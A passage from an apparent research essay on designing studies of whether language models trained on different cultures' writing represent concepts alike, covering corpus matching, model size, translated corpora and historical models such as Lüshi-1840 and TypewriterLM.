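Matching the topics of the corpora too closely could remove the cultural differences the study is meant to detect. If Chinese authors write more often about grandparents who raise their grandchildren, for example, giving every corpus the same amount of text about grandparents would erase part of the difference in how cultures represent families. But without any matching, a corpus full of recipes and another full of court reports would differ for reasons unrelated to culture.

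A reasonable compromise is to match broad genres, such as news, fiction and reference works, but leave the subjects within them unmatched. The researchers could then repeat the study with finer matching. If the authors' effect shrank, the size of the drop would show how much of it comes from people's choice of subjects rather than how they write about them.

Small models may also fail to show convergence that larger ones would reach. Chang and colleagues report that the Goldfish models averaged 78.8% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, but only 52.3% on choosing the right ending for a story. Low agreement between two such models could mean that neither had learned much about the concept.

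Modest differences in training text can still affect small models. Liu trained one model with 294 million parameters on Chinese books from before 1840 and another on the same books plus later court records and other late books, which added only 2.7% more text. The two models predicted accounts of events up to the 1810s about equally well. From the 1820s, where the added records began, the model trained without them did clearly worse. But Liu measured how well the models predicted text, and such additions may affect the arrangement of concepts less.

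The best safeguard is to repeat the study with models and corpora of several sizes. If the effect of who wrote the text shrinks steadily as both grow, the models may be approaching a structure that doesn't depend on the writers. If the effect stays the same or grows, that would fit shared culture better. Size could also change how much translationese matters. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that among models with 124 to 774 million parameters trained only on machine-translated text, the larger ones performed better on native text.

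### What researchers could do with existing models

Researchers could already run a partial test for some languages. Kunz followed the Goldfish recipe, and her source languages include Arabic and Swahili, so separate models exist for original English, original Arabic and English translated from Arabic. If it matters who wrote the text, the model trained on translated English should agree with the Arabic model more than the model trained on original English does.

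A positive result would be suggestive but not conclusive, because some web pages may appear in Arabic in one corpus and in translation in the other. Traces of Arabic grammar in the translations could also raise the agreement. A complete test would also need a model trained on Arabic translated from English, corpora with no documents in common, and several models of each kind.

The corpora for a complete test already exist for a few languages closer to English. Idahl and colleagues provide English pages translated into Swedish, Icelandic and Maltese. FineTranslations covers the opposite direction, with web pages translated into English from more than 500 languages, including those three, alongside the originals. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) reports Hugging Face's view that the English versions keep much of the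 original cultural information. A Swedish study could test the method but would provide little evidence of universality, because Swedish and English speakers have been in contact for so long.

*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) offers simpler texts that are easier to inspect. It covers 45 languages, but only nine have the equivalent of 100 million English words. Gaps were filled largely with film and television subtitles. Many of these are translations, which would have to be removed from any corpus meant to represent a language's own authors.

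### Models trained only on historical text

If a model trained on today's Chinese writing and one trained on today's English writing represent stone and water very similarly, some of that similarity could come from contact between Chinese and English writers. Older Chinese and English books are more culturally distant from each other than anything on the web.

Liu trained the main model, Lüshi-1840, which has 983 million parameters, on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840. Dating the books was difficult because the digital collections don't give publication dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered modern material.

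For the second corpus, Liu used a language model to date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening lines, then deleted paragraphs with signs of later writing. Some late text remained, including 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924 in one medical classic and at least four books that appear to have been written after 1840. The corpus also has less text from about 1820 onward, because the court chronicles for those years were compiled later.

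In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from Harvard Library's digitised books. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details that could reveal later knowledge. Such leaks are hard to prevent, and they note that Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

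It would be better to train new, matched models on the two collections than to compare Lüshi-1840 with TypewriterLM directly, because those two differ in size, tokenizer and amount of text. The English collection should include only books from before 1840. Researchers could then compare how similar the representations are in the pre-1840 Chinese and English models with how similar they are in modern Chinese and English models. If the modern pair represented stone and water much more similarly, contact since 1840 would be a plausible reason.

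The main obstacle is that the two historical corpora differ in genre. Liu's corpus consists largely of official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, whereas the Harvard books cover literature, science, law and philosophy. For a fair comparison, the modern corpora would need a similar imbalance. Modern editors also added all the punctuation in the Chinese texts.

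Chinese authors before 1840 also had contact with the rest of the world. Many Chinese Buddhist scriptures are translations from Indian languages, and Matteo Ricci and Xu Guangqi published a Chinese translation of part of Euclid's *Elements* in 1607. Liu also lists a Japanese model with a cutoff of 1868, but Japanese authors had borrowed from Chinese writing for so long that the model would not represent a fully separate culture. Using historical models could greatly reduce contact between English and Chinese sources, but a convincing study would still need several other traditions with enough surviving text to train a model.
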